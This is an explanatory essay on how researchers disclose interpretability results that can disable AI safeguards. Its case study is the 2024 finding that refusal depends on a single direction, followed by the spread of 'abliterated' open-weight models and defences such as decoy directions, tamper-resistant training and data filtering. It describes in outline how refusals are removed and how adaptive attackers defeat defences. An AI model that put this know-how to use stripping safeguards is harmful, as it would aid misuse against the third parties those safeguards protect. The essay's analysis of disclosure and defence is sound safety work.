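# Disclosure of interpretability findings that can disable AI safeguards

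## Background on security disclosure, interpretability and released weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Some of its results show where in a model to find a safeguard, which is anything meant to stop the model from helping with harm. A developer can use such a result to strengthen the safeguard, but someone else can use it to disable it. A researcher who finds such a result must decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when.

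Computer security has a settled practice for disclosing flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and tells the public later, by agreement. This practice is based on the assumption that somebody can fix the flaw. That assumption mostly fails when a developer has published a model for anyone to download, and it is not obvious how much of the practice is then worth keeping.

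### Weights and safeguards

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training process, rather than engineers, sets these numbers, adjusting them bit by bit as it works through enormous quantities of text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this process. In almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

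A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Such a model is called hosted, or closed. If the company publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several arrangements in between, such as letting customers train a model further without giving them the weights. It also distinguishes open-weight from open-source models, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known open-weight models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models.

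Safety training follows the first round of training. Human annotators rate the model's answers, and training shifts the weights towards answers that they rate well. Developers use this stage to instil refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. They also train models on known attacks, and some filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. All of these measures take effect through the model's weights.

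Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters screen what users send and what the model sends back, monitors track its written reasoning or internal computations, and the company can log suspicious activity or shut the system down. When someone downloads a model, the trained-in safeguards come with it, but filters and monitors are separate, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them. An open-weight model's safety therefore depends far more on its training than a hosted model's does, and that training is fragile. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety by training it further for their own purposes.

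### Why a map of a safeguard has two uses

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways of finding out what happens inside a network. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components, propose a role for each, and test the proposal. In concept-based work, they start with a human concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it. Both are difficult because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the parts engineers built into the network are seldom the ones that explain its behaviour.

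Interpretability research has practical aims. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to control it more precisely. They list several aims for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and modifying internal mechanisms and parameters so that the model's behaviour better suits "our needs". Others with a copy of the weights may want to modify the model to suit needs that differ from the developer's.

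The way researchers prove such findings makes the two uses even harder to separate. Suppose some internal component is active whenever a model refuses. The component might accompany refusal without causing it, so the convincing test is to interfere with it and see whether the refusals change. A researcher who succeeds has shown what the safeguard consists of and has also turned it off, at least in the laboratory. A safeguard-disabling finding is a research result about a model's internals that also shows how someone could switch off a safeguard. The best-known case is a 2024 result on refusal.

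Defenders can also use this knowledge. A developer who knows which internal activity is associated with refusal could watch for inputs that suppress it, or check whether a new training method makes the safeguard harder to disable. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic began analysing model internals in 2025 to study what its models understand about their own situation. This kind of work would suffer if researchers did not share their results.

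### How coordinated disclosure works

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A method for switching off a model's refusals fits this definition.

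In an ordinary case, someone finds a flaw in a web browser and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the browser. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors share the flaw, the finder may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor's analysts confirm that the flaw is real and rank it against other reports. Engineers then write and test a patch, a change that removes the flaw from copies already in use. While they work, everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, which CERT/CC defines as an informal agreement to refrain from publishing until some future point. When the embargo ends, the vendor and the finder publish an advisory describing the flaw and the remedy, and users install the patch. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts deployment last, after the public announcement. This order makes sense because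 many users learn only from the announcement that there is a patch to install.

ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard for vulnerability disclosure. It gives vendors requirements and recommendations on receiving reports and publishing remedies, with the goal of reducing the risk from exploitation (ISO, 2018). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what vendors do between those two steps. ISO confirmed the disclosure standard in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

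For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors decide how long an embargo should last. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found the results unimpressive because many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not the vendor had finished, and 90 days became the usual period. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is stricter, allowing 45 days from the first report whether or not a patch exists, though CERT/CC moves the date for unusually serious threats or for repairs that require changing a technical standard.

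These periods are now shrinking. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would cut its 90-day period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team also dropped the extra 30 days of secrecy it had allowed after a fix to give users time to install it. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* set a limit of 30 days for the more serious flaws it reports to others and 45 days for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both organisations give the same reason, that AI now finds flaws so quickly that someone else may find the same flaw before the first finder's embargo ends.

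### Silence and full disclosure

Coordinated disclosure developed as a middle course between two older practices. A 2001 history on the mailing list Information Security News describes secrecy as the norm in the early years of networked computing, when people who found a flaw told the vendor privately and trusted it to act. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists several motives for telling nobody, including protecting trade secrets, avoiding bad press, and hoping that attackers will never notice the flaw. Nobody can say how well silence works, because both its successes and its failures stay hidden.

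Full disclosure is the opposite policy. The finder publishes everything, typically including a proof of concept (working material that demonstrates the flaw, such as code), and may give the vendor little or no warning. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, argued that secrecy rests on two bad assumptions: that attackers cannot find flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money on fixing flaws nobody knows about. Supporters also say that full disclosure lets other researchers reproduce the result and lets customers defend themselves or buy something else. A scientific paper published with its code and without advance notice to anyone is full disclosure by this description.

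Limited disclosure is a middle course. The finder announces that a flaw exists and tells users enough to protect themselves, but withholds the technical details to slow attackers down until the flaw is fixed. Like coordinated disclosure, this allows time for a repair.

### Four conditions

Coordinated disclosure asks the public to stay ignorant of a danger for a while. That is a fair request if four things hold:

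1. One identifiable party is responsible for the flawed product.
2. That party can make a patch.
3. The patch reaches the people who use the product.
4. The secret holds until then.

In ordinary software, the vendor is usually the responsible party and the best placed to fix a flaw. CERT/CC encountered an exception in machine learning when it published a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by a very common method. It could not say whom to notify, because the method's inventors had not deployed it in anyone's product and there was no list of the developers who had.

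Even when everyone is willing to fix a flaw, getting the fix to users is the weak point. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the delay between a fix and its installation the "patch gap" and points to an earlier delay that people tend to overlook. A chip maker may repair its driver promptly, but the phone makers that depend on the driver may take months to pass the repair on. The phone remains vulnerable until the update is installed. The gap varies greatly by product. According to CERT/CC, online services can often update most customers quickly, while installed software takes longer because someone has to act. Some household and industrial devices need new firmware or physical replacement, which may never happen.

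Secrecy is currently the hardest condition to meet. Leaks become more likely as more parties join an embargo and as it lasts longer, and independent rediscovery can end it at any time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a 2026 case in which a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Within hours, other people who had found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Patches also reveal the flaws they fix. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can instantly turn a patch into a usable attack.

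### Hosted models and open-weight models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, without altering the model. Coordinated disclosure of a jailbreak in a hosted model works much as it does for an online service. The company that runs the model is clearly responsible for responding. It can add a filter, retrain the model or restrict the accounts involved, and one change covers all users because they all reach the model through the company's servers. These fixes are seldom complete. Bengio and colleagues describe a game of cat and mouse between developers and attackers, and mention a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Still, the company can usually block the reported jailbreak, and keeping it private for a few weeks while the company does so protects people.

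If a finding shows how to disable an open-weight model's safeguards, the weakness is harder to patch than the browser flaw was. An engineer could fix the browser flaw by correcting the code, but a model's refusal is a pattern in a file of numbers, which anyone with the file can change. The developer can train a new version whose refusals are harder to remove, and researchers are working on models that resist tampering, but Bengio and colleagues judge that this has so far been difficult to do robustly. Even if it succeeded completely, it would protect only the new version.

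Delivery fails more thoroughly because people can copy and pass on the weights indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites can take a file down, which deters casual users but doesn't stop anyone who has already saved the file or can find it elsewhere. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

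Motives for installing a fix also differ between browsers and released models, and this may matter more than the technical obstacles. A flaw in a browser endangers its owner, so she has every reason to install the patch and delays only out of ignorance or inconvenience. A person who wants a model without refusals is the source of the danger, and he holds the copy that needs patching. He will decline the update however well the developer distributes it, and he can circulate a copy with the refusals removed to people who could not have made one. New releases and some partial repairs still do some good, but only for users who were not seeking to remove the refusals. A firm that has built a customer-service product on the same model, for example, is in the browser owner's position and would probably welcome a better version.

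Hosted models are less exposed to these risks, because an outsider cannot alter their weights and so can do little directly with a finding about their internals. But Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model unobserved to find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares. The closed model's developer can then respond on its own servers if it learns of the weakness in time.

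Existing disclosure policies disagree about what to do when no patch is coming. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it cannot or will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the technical details and stops treating the matter as a vulnerability. When a flaw is slow to repair, as with critical infrastructure, Anthropic agrees a longer timetable with the vendor. CERT/CC likewise extends its 45-day disclosure period when a change is hard to make. Extra time is useful if a repair is on its way, but no repair is coming for copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so those copies will be as easy to alter after 90 days as they were at the start.

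## The 2024 refusal finding and what followed its publication

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 popular chat models, which anyone could already download, depended on a small, removable part of their internal workings. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that different kinds of refusal correspond to distinct internal patterns, but the original account was accurate enough to use, and many people used it.

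Arditi and colleagues posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on a discussion site for AI safety researchers on 27 April 2024. The preview included a working demonstration, so it was close to full disclosure. They released the finished paper in June and presented it that year at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

### Why the authors published

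In the preview, Arditi and colleagues discussed whether publication was a good idea, arguing mainly that the weakness was already known. Other researchers had shown that further training on harmful examples could cheaply undo a chat model's safety training, and for every model in the study, a version without any safety training was also public. Arditi and colleagues granted that their method was simpler and cheaper still, but it was not the first, and they concluded that disclosing it introduced no new risk. Their position had shifted slightly by June, when they conceded in the paper that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards but denied that it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights.

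They also expected benefits. The result was further evidence that safety training is brittle, and they hoped it would inform future decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models and push researchers towards sturdier training methods.

The premise that people already knew refusals could be removed before Arditi and colleagues published their finding holds up well. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that stripped most of the protections from a large open model through further training, for under $200. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The number of new ones each month began to climb in April 2023, a year before the preview appeared, and rose from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025.

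### An old weakness and an easier route

The paper's argument covered whether people already knew about the weakness, but not how many of them could exploit it. Removing refusals through further training takes data, computing power and some patience, so many people who would have liked a model without refusals may never have made one.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, came to a similar view. In a later comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, he recalled thinking that anyone who really cared would retrain a model, and that one such person would be enough because everybody else could use the result. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, because there turned out to be "real demand". He guessed that the new method was easier and cheaper, and that other people had written good software and tutorials for it. This mattered most to hobbyists with little computing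 power.

The new method did not immediately replace training on unsuitable data as a way to make uncensored models. By July 2025, more than a year after the preview, Lin and colleagues could attribute 548 uncensored models to the new method and 1,620 to training. These figures are approximate because they rely on developers' descriptions of their own models. The new method appealed to developers because it was convenient, though it was no more effective. In tests by Lin and colleagues, models made with it answered 68% of harmful prompts and models made by training answered 78%, but each figure is based on only a dozen models.

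In late 2025, a developer outside the research group released a tool that automated the job. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that people published about 89 newly modified models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Before the tool, making these models required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, similarly said in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by National Public Radio, that the work used to require a senior specialist at a leading lab.

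The tool accounts for only part of the increase. According to 10a Labs, it produced a little over half of the new models in early 2026. The others still numbered about 150 a month, well above the earlier average. More open-weight models were available to modify by then, and interest was growing anyway. Some of the tool's users would presumably have used another method without it.

Still, there was a gap in the authors' reasoning. They assessed the method as they had released it, a research result with a demonstration, but the version that spread most widely was one somebody else made easier to use a year and a half later. This would have been hard to forecast in detail, but it wasn't a remote possibility, since programmers routinely turn published methods into convenient software.

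### Counting the modified copies

A modified copy is a redistributed version of an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Uploaders often label such copies "abliterated" or "uncensored", which makes them easy to search for but hard to count. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 that July. An early comment by one of the refusal paper's authors had put the number at over 2,000. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, though they are often treated as start and end points.

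| Source | Date | Count | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU | 2024 | about 600 | "abliterated" models |
| Early comment by an author | undated | over 2,000 | "abliterated" models |
| Later comment by Nanda | undated | about 5,000 | "abliterated" in the model's name |
| WYSU | May 2026 | over 6,000 | "abliterated" models |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | more than 6,500 | three labels together |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | uncensored models of all kinds, including repackaged ones |
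| Sokhansanj | October 2025 | 8,608 | repositories matching safety-related keywords |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | original modified models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 8,164 | compressed repackagings of modified models |

The first four rows measure roughly the same thing and show about a tenfold rise in two years. The July 2026 figure also includes other labels, so the increase from 6,000 to 6,500 is not evidence of a slowdown.

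Most of the larger totals consist of repackaged models. Volunteers compress a modified model so it will run on an ordinary computer, then upload the result as a separate item. 10a Labs found 2.4 repackagings for every original, with three accounts responsible for 52% of them. These duplicates make the supply look more varied than it is and make it harder to take down.

Automatic sorting adds its own errors. 10a Labs had a language model classify the search results and did not check its decisions against human judgement. Lin and colleagues did check theirs, but their definition was so broad that the most-downloaded entry in their data is an official release from the French company Mistral, with no safeguards removed.

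Download figures are an imperfect measure of how many people use a model. Nanda mentioned three modified models with more than 100,000 downloads each, but Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user. One person may download a model again for each new rented machine, while a thousand people using a service built on one copy may add only a single download.

The modified copies tend to work as advertised. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on unsafe requests and found that they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which Anthropic modified GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it through three standard tests of refusal. The original scored about 90% on each, while the modified version scored between 2% and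 12% and lost little capability. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, and Wright argues that commercial rivalry drives part of the alarm about open weights.

### Evidence of harm

The number of modified copies does not show how much harm they do. People run them on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the hosting site can see the requests. WYSU reported only anecdotes: X users who said they made pornography with the models, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research an attack, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a removal tool to another. It also mentioned defensive uses, including cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

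Developers' descriptions of their models give a rough idea of demand. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions and tags of the 11,598 models they had found. General uncensored content was the most common, with 5,056 models, followed by sexual role-play with 3,446. Only 413 advertised offensive cybersecurity, but criminals have little reason to state their purpose publicly and can use general-purpose models instead.

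The applications people build on these models should be more revealing, but studies of them disagree sharply. 10a Labs examined 1,643 publicly shared projects that use uncensored models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues examined 229 and judged most to be benign, with 14 designed for what they called malicious services, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling. Different search terms and definitions probably explain the disagreement as much as any change between 2025 and 2026.

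10a Labs also found that the number of new applications began to grow faster in mid-2025, some months before the automated removal tool appeared. This coincided with improvements to a service that made modified models easier to install. If those improvements explain the faster growth, use depends more on convenient distribution than on the number of copies, and the surge in copies after the tool's release is weaker evidence of harm than it seems.

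Security officials worry most about terrorist use. In July 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism reported a pilot test of how AI models answer requests for help with terrorism. Its researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The researchers covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in their catalogue and worded each request in three ways: with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's enquiry. Each test was one written question and one answer, without a jailbreak.

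Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help. Two of the 27 models were modified copies that the public could download, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These rates are strong evidence that removing safeguards makes a model more willing to assist, though two copies chosen as a worst case cannot represent thousands. The danger also depends on the quality of the answers, because a model may agree to help and then answer badly.

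Across the test, presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, even though the technical content stayed the same. A malicious user could therefore get a good deal of help from an unmodified model, and a persistent one might get more than this single-question test could detect. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to over 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. The published total does not separate modified copies from ordinary chatbots, so it does not show how much the copies contributed.

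### Whether the copies would have appeared anyway

Even with a reliable measure of harm, it would be unclear how much of the harm to attribute to the paper. In the comment where he admitted underestimating demand, Nanda still believed that modified models would have been available without the paper and that it had made no big difference to their availability.

A fair amount of evidence supports him. Uncensored models were multiplying before the preview appeared. Further training removed refusals at least as effectively as the technique it described, and was still the more common method a year later. Other researchers were close to the same result. When the preview appeared, Andy Zou objected that his group's 2023 work had already shown much the same thing. Arditi and colleagues disputed this but added a section crediting the earlier research. If they had kept quiet, someone else might well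 have published a usable version within a year or so, although nobody can know that.

However, the fact that some modified copies would exist does not mean that this many would exist this soon. Nanda's original thought, that one determined person is enough, applies to one model at a time. A popular model will attract such a person under almost any conditions, but an obscure model, or a new release that few people have tried, may not attract one for some time if removing refusal is laborious. An easy method makes it more likely that someone will modify these models soon. 10a Labs found one producer who had used the automated tool on 72 families of models in 79 days, which would have taken a remarkable amount of work with the older method.

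The paper most likely led to more modified models and made them appear sooner. It probably made much less difference to whether a determined attacker could obtain one. The effect may have been larger for casual users, most of whom are just curious, though a few would otherwise have given up at the first refusal. Nobody has measured how many such people there are, and any final verdict on the decision to publish depends heavily on that number.

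The benefits are only somewhat easier to see. Nanda reported more than 400 citations and follow-up research inside all the leading AI companies, including a paper from Meta on guarding against the method. He thought the paper's effect on research outweighed its other effects. He was doubtful that it had informed release decisions, as its authors had hoped. He thought it had probably made people more aware of how fragile open safeguards are, but he did not know whether that had changed anything.

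Two years later, there is little sign that the finding has changed how developers protect open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism knew of no major open-weight release for which the developer had published a test of how well its safeguards resist removal. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in 2026 with refusals that Anthropic could remove using a well-known technique. US lawmakers attended a demonstration of modified models in April 2026, so at least some people who could change the rules are aware of the problem.

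### Safeguard or censorship

Some people who make modified copies do not accept that there is a harm to weigh. The developer of the automated tool, who calls refusals censorship, told WYSU that very few companies decide what is acceptable. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". He regards AI models as tools for retrieving information, like search engines, and sees criminal use as a consequence of that.

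A reader made a version of this complaint as early as April 2024, in a comment on the preview. The reader argued that a model that does what its user asks is behaving properly, and that safety researchers were treating corporate censorship as safety. One author agreed that a lot of corporate censorship was "dumb", but he expected later models to be capable of helping terrorists make better biological weapons, and he wanted those models to refuse.

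The complaint is strongest where a refusal protects nobody, as when a model declines to write fiction for adults or to explain a security flaw to the person who has to fix it. Judging by developers' own descriptions, a large share of demand is for such uses. The complaint is much weaker for weapons and fraud, where someone other than the user is at risk. Modified copies rarely separate the two kinds of request, so a person who wanted racier fiction gets, and can pass on, a model that will also help with malware.

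Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he objected to offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks. It took one down in October 2026 but left similar ones up.

Arditi is less certain. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he said in the same article, speaking about whether such models belong on Hugging Face, a narrower question than whether he and his colleagues should have published. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the article, adds that Arditi favours a middle course between models under their developers' full control and models with almost no limits, in which researchers would look for ways to let people customise a model without removing all of its safeguards. In the same report,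 Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubted that the benefits of modified models outweigh their risks.

Arditi's middle course would require loosening one kind of refusal while leaving another intact. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers mixed evidence on whether this is possible. Refusals on safety grounds look different inside a model from refusals that arise because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But when the researchers tried to adjust the different kinds separately, each adjustment produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

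## What can still be repaired after weights are public

Nobody can patch a copy of an open-weight model without the holder's consent. Much can still be repaired, because most of these models also run on companies' servers and usually have a successor in preparation. The times below are rough estimates and assume that the people who can make each repair are willing to.

| Where the model is | Who can act | How fast | What remains exposed |
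|---|---|---|---|
| Copies already downloaded | Each copy's owner | Whenever the owner chooses, or never | Every copy whose owner wants the refusals gone |
| The developer's next release | The developer | Weeks to months | All earlier versions |
| A model not yet released | The developer, who can also cancel the release | Minutes for some defences, many months for others | Whatever attackers can undo afterwards |
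| Companies that host the model | The hosting company | Hours to days | Private copies and less careful hosts |
| Sites that distribute modified copies | The site | Days, once it has decided | Copies that people have saved or moved elsewhere |

### Copies already downloaded

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

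A developer can publish corrected weights and ask everyone to switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, that such an update works only if downstream developers adopt it voluntarily. Even firms that would willingly switch seldom need to. For example, a new paper on removing refusals does not enable outsiders to alter a bank's customer-service model, because they would still need access to the bank's servers. The bank would benefit from a new version mainly if the finding also helped outsiders write jailbreaks, or if the bank's own further training had accidentally weakened the safeguards.

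For downloaded copies, then, the claim that no patch is possible is very nearly true.

### Companies that host the model

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the weights on their own servers and sell access. These companies are likely to matter more as models grow. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups.

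A host can respond to a reported weakness as quickly as the developer of a closed model, and in much the same ways. Some developers publish a safety filter along with the model, which a conscientious host can use as a starting point.

A finding about a model's internals is more useful to a host's customers if the host also sells further training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used such services to weaken models' safeguards, including those of closed models. A host could inspect the training data customers submit, or test each altered model before running it. It has much less control over customers who rent a bare machine and install a model themselves.

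### Making refusals harder to remove

A developer can try to give its next release safeguards that survive tampering. Tamper-resistant training aims to spread a safeguard so deeply through the model that removing it takes an effort closer to training the model again. But according to Tse and colleagues, attackers can often undo current methods with a small amount of further training. Unlearning methods, which try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, have turned out to hide the knowledge more than remove it, and researchers have brought it back with a handful of training examples on unrelated subjects. Tse and colleagues add that tests of a safeguard can make it look more durable than it is.

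Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. How difficult it must be depends on the attacker. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and warn that the stronger groups can supply the weaker ones. Stopping most hobbyists would therefore achieve more for an obscure model than for a popular one.

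A cheaper approach is to alter a finished model shortly before publishing it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) do this in *Decoy Direction Optimization* by planting a decoy in the model. Someone who looks for the refusal mechanism in the usual way finds and removes the decoy, while the real mechanism keeps working. The defence takes about two minutes on a single processor, and each run costs 30 to 450 times less than comparable defences that require safety retraining. It also depends on interpretability, because the defender has to know where the refusal mechanism is before planting the decoy, so the 2024 finding contributed to this defence as well as to an attack.

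Muhamed and colleagues tested the defence on six families of models. With the decoy in place, the standard removal method got answers to fewer than 10% of harmful requests in every family. They tested one small Meta model in more detail:

| Attack on the Meta model | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard removal method | 85% | 1.8% |
| Automated removal tool | 88.7% | 18% |
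| Attacker who adapts to the defence | not given | up to 65% |

The last result is discouraging, but the best of the expensive defences did only slightly better, at 58%. A decoy is most useful against people who run a ready-made tool and give up when it fails.

The tests also assume that the attacker does not have the original, undefended model and does not train the defended one further. The defence therefore cannot rescue a model that is already public, since anyone can go back to the version without the decoy. The tests also leave out further training, an older and inexpensive method of attack. Muhamed and colleagues justify this by arguing that ready-made tools dominate tampering with open models. By the count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, training was still the more common method in July 2025, although the automated tool had not yet appeared. Blocking the ready-made tools would still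 help if convenience drew in the hobbyists, as Nanda came to believe.

Other proposals are arriving quickly. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests training models to refuse in more varied wording, which can weaken the standard attack. *INSEP* (2026) aims to leave no separable refusal mechanism for attackers to remove. It also lists the attacks that each earlier defence was tested against in its own paper. Defenders have mostly chosen which attacks to test against, so their results are hard to rank.

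### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals exposes less harmful knowledge if the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training text. Interpretability findings threaten this safeguard less than they threaten refusal, because filtering doesn't depend on a mechanism inside the model that someone could switch off.

In the best-known study, *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch after removing text relevant to biological threats, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models substantially resisted learning it, even when trained on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Several of them, including O'Brien, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so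 some enthusiasm is to be expected. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available and find no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering training data made no useful difference to gpt-oss, and they suspect that implementation details matter a great deal. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire scientific field, and less well when they target a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. And because filtering has to come before training, a developer who learns of a problem in a finished model would have to filter the data and train the model again from scratch.

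Hacking is particularly hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, is unusually informative because the company measured the model with and without the removal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart had tested the earlier K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

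As Moonshot trained the successor, its skill at exploiting flaws kept rising, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the rise to security material in two later stages of training. It removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, giving it the source code and a short hint. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

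| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably for two reasons. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its first round of training. And a model that programs very well already has much of what it needs to write an exploit.

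Moonshot's stated goal was only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier takes the argument seriously but calls 81% a high figure for a model that anyone can download. The practical effect was even smaller, because someone who wanted the missing points could use the DeepSeek model instead.

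Still, the removal of the security training has probably lasted longer than the refusals. Moonshot promised on its product site, Kimi, to release the weights by 4 November. A week after that date, Stokel-Walker reported that an uploader was already advertising an unrestricted version. Anyone who uses that version gets a model that no longer refuses but still lacks the security training, unless someone has added it back.

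### Testing the model without its safeguards

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and ask whether the model is safe to release anyway. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden target.

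Even after this treatment, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have raised biological capability slightly beyond that of other open models, but not substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This approach does not depend on predicting how long a refusal will last, and the web browser partly accounts for a weakness of data filtering, which is that a model may be able to look up knowledge it lacks. But the result estimates what one team could get out of the model in 2025. Other people have had the weights ever since and can apply later techniques to them. Tse and colleagues raise a different problem with the comparison with existing models, which is that several releases can each add a risk small enough to look acceptable but together add a lot.

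If a test goes badly, the developer can still keep the model hosted or limit downloads to approved users. It can also release the model in stages. Z.ai had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider hosted access, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as good practice, though Z.ai helped write the document. The stages gave outsiders time to find problems while the company could still respond, but Anthropic's later test showed that a known technique could still remove the model's refusals.

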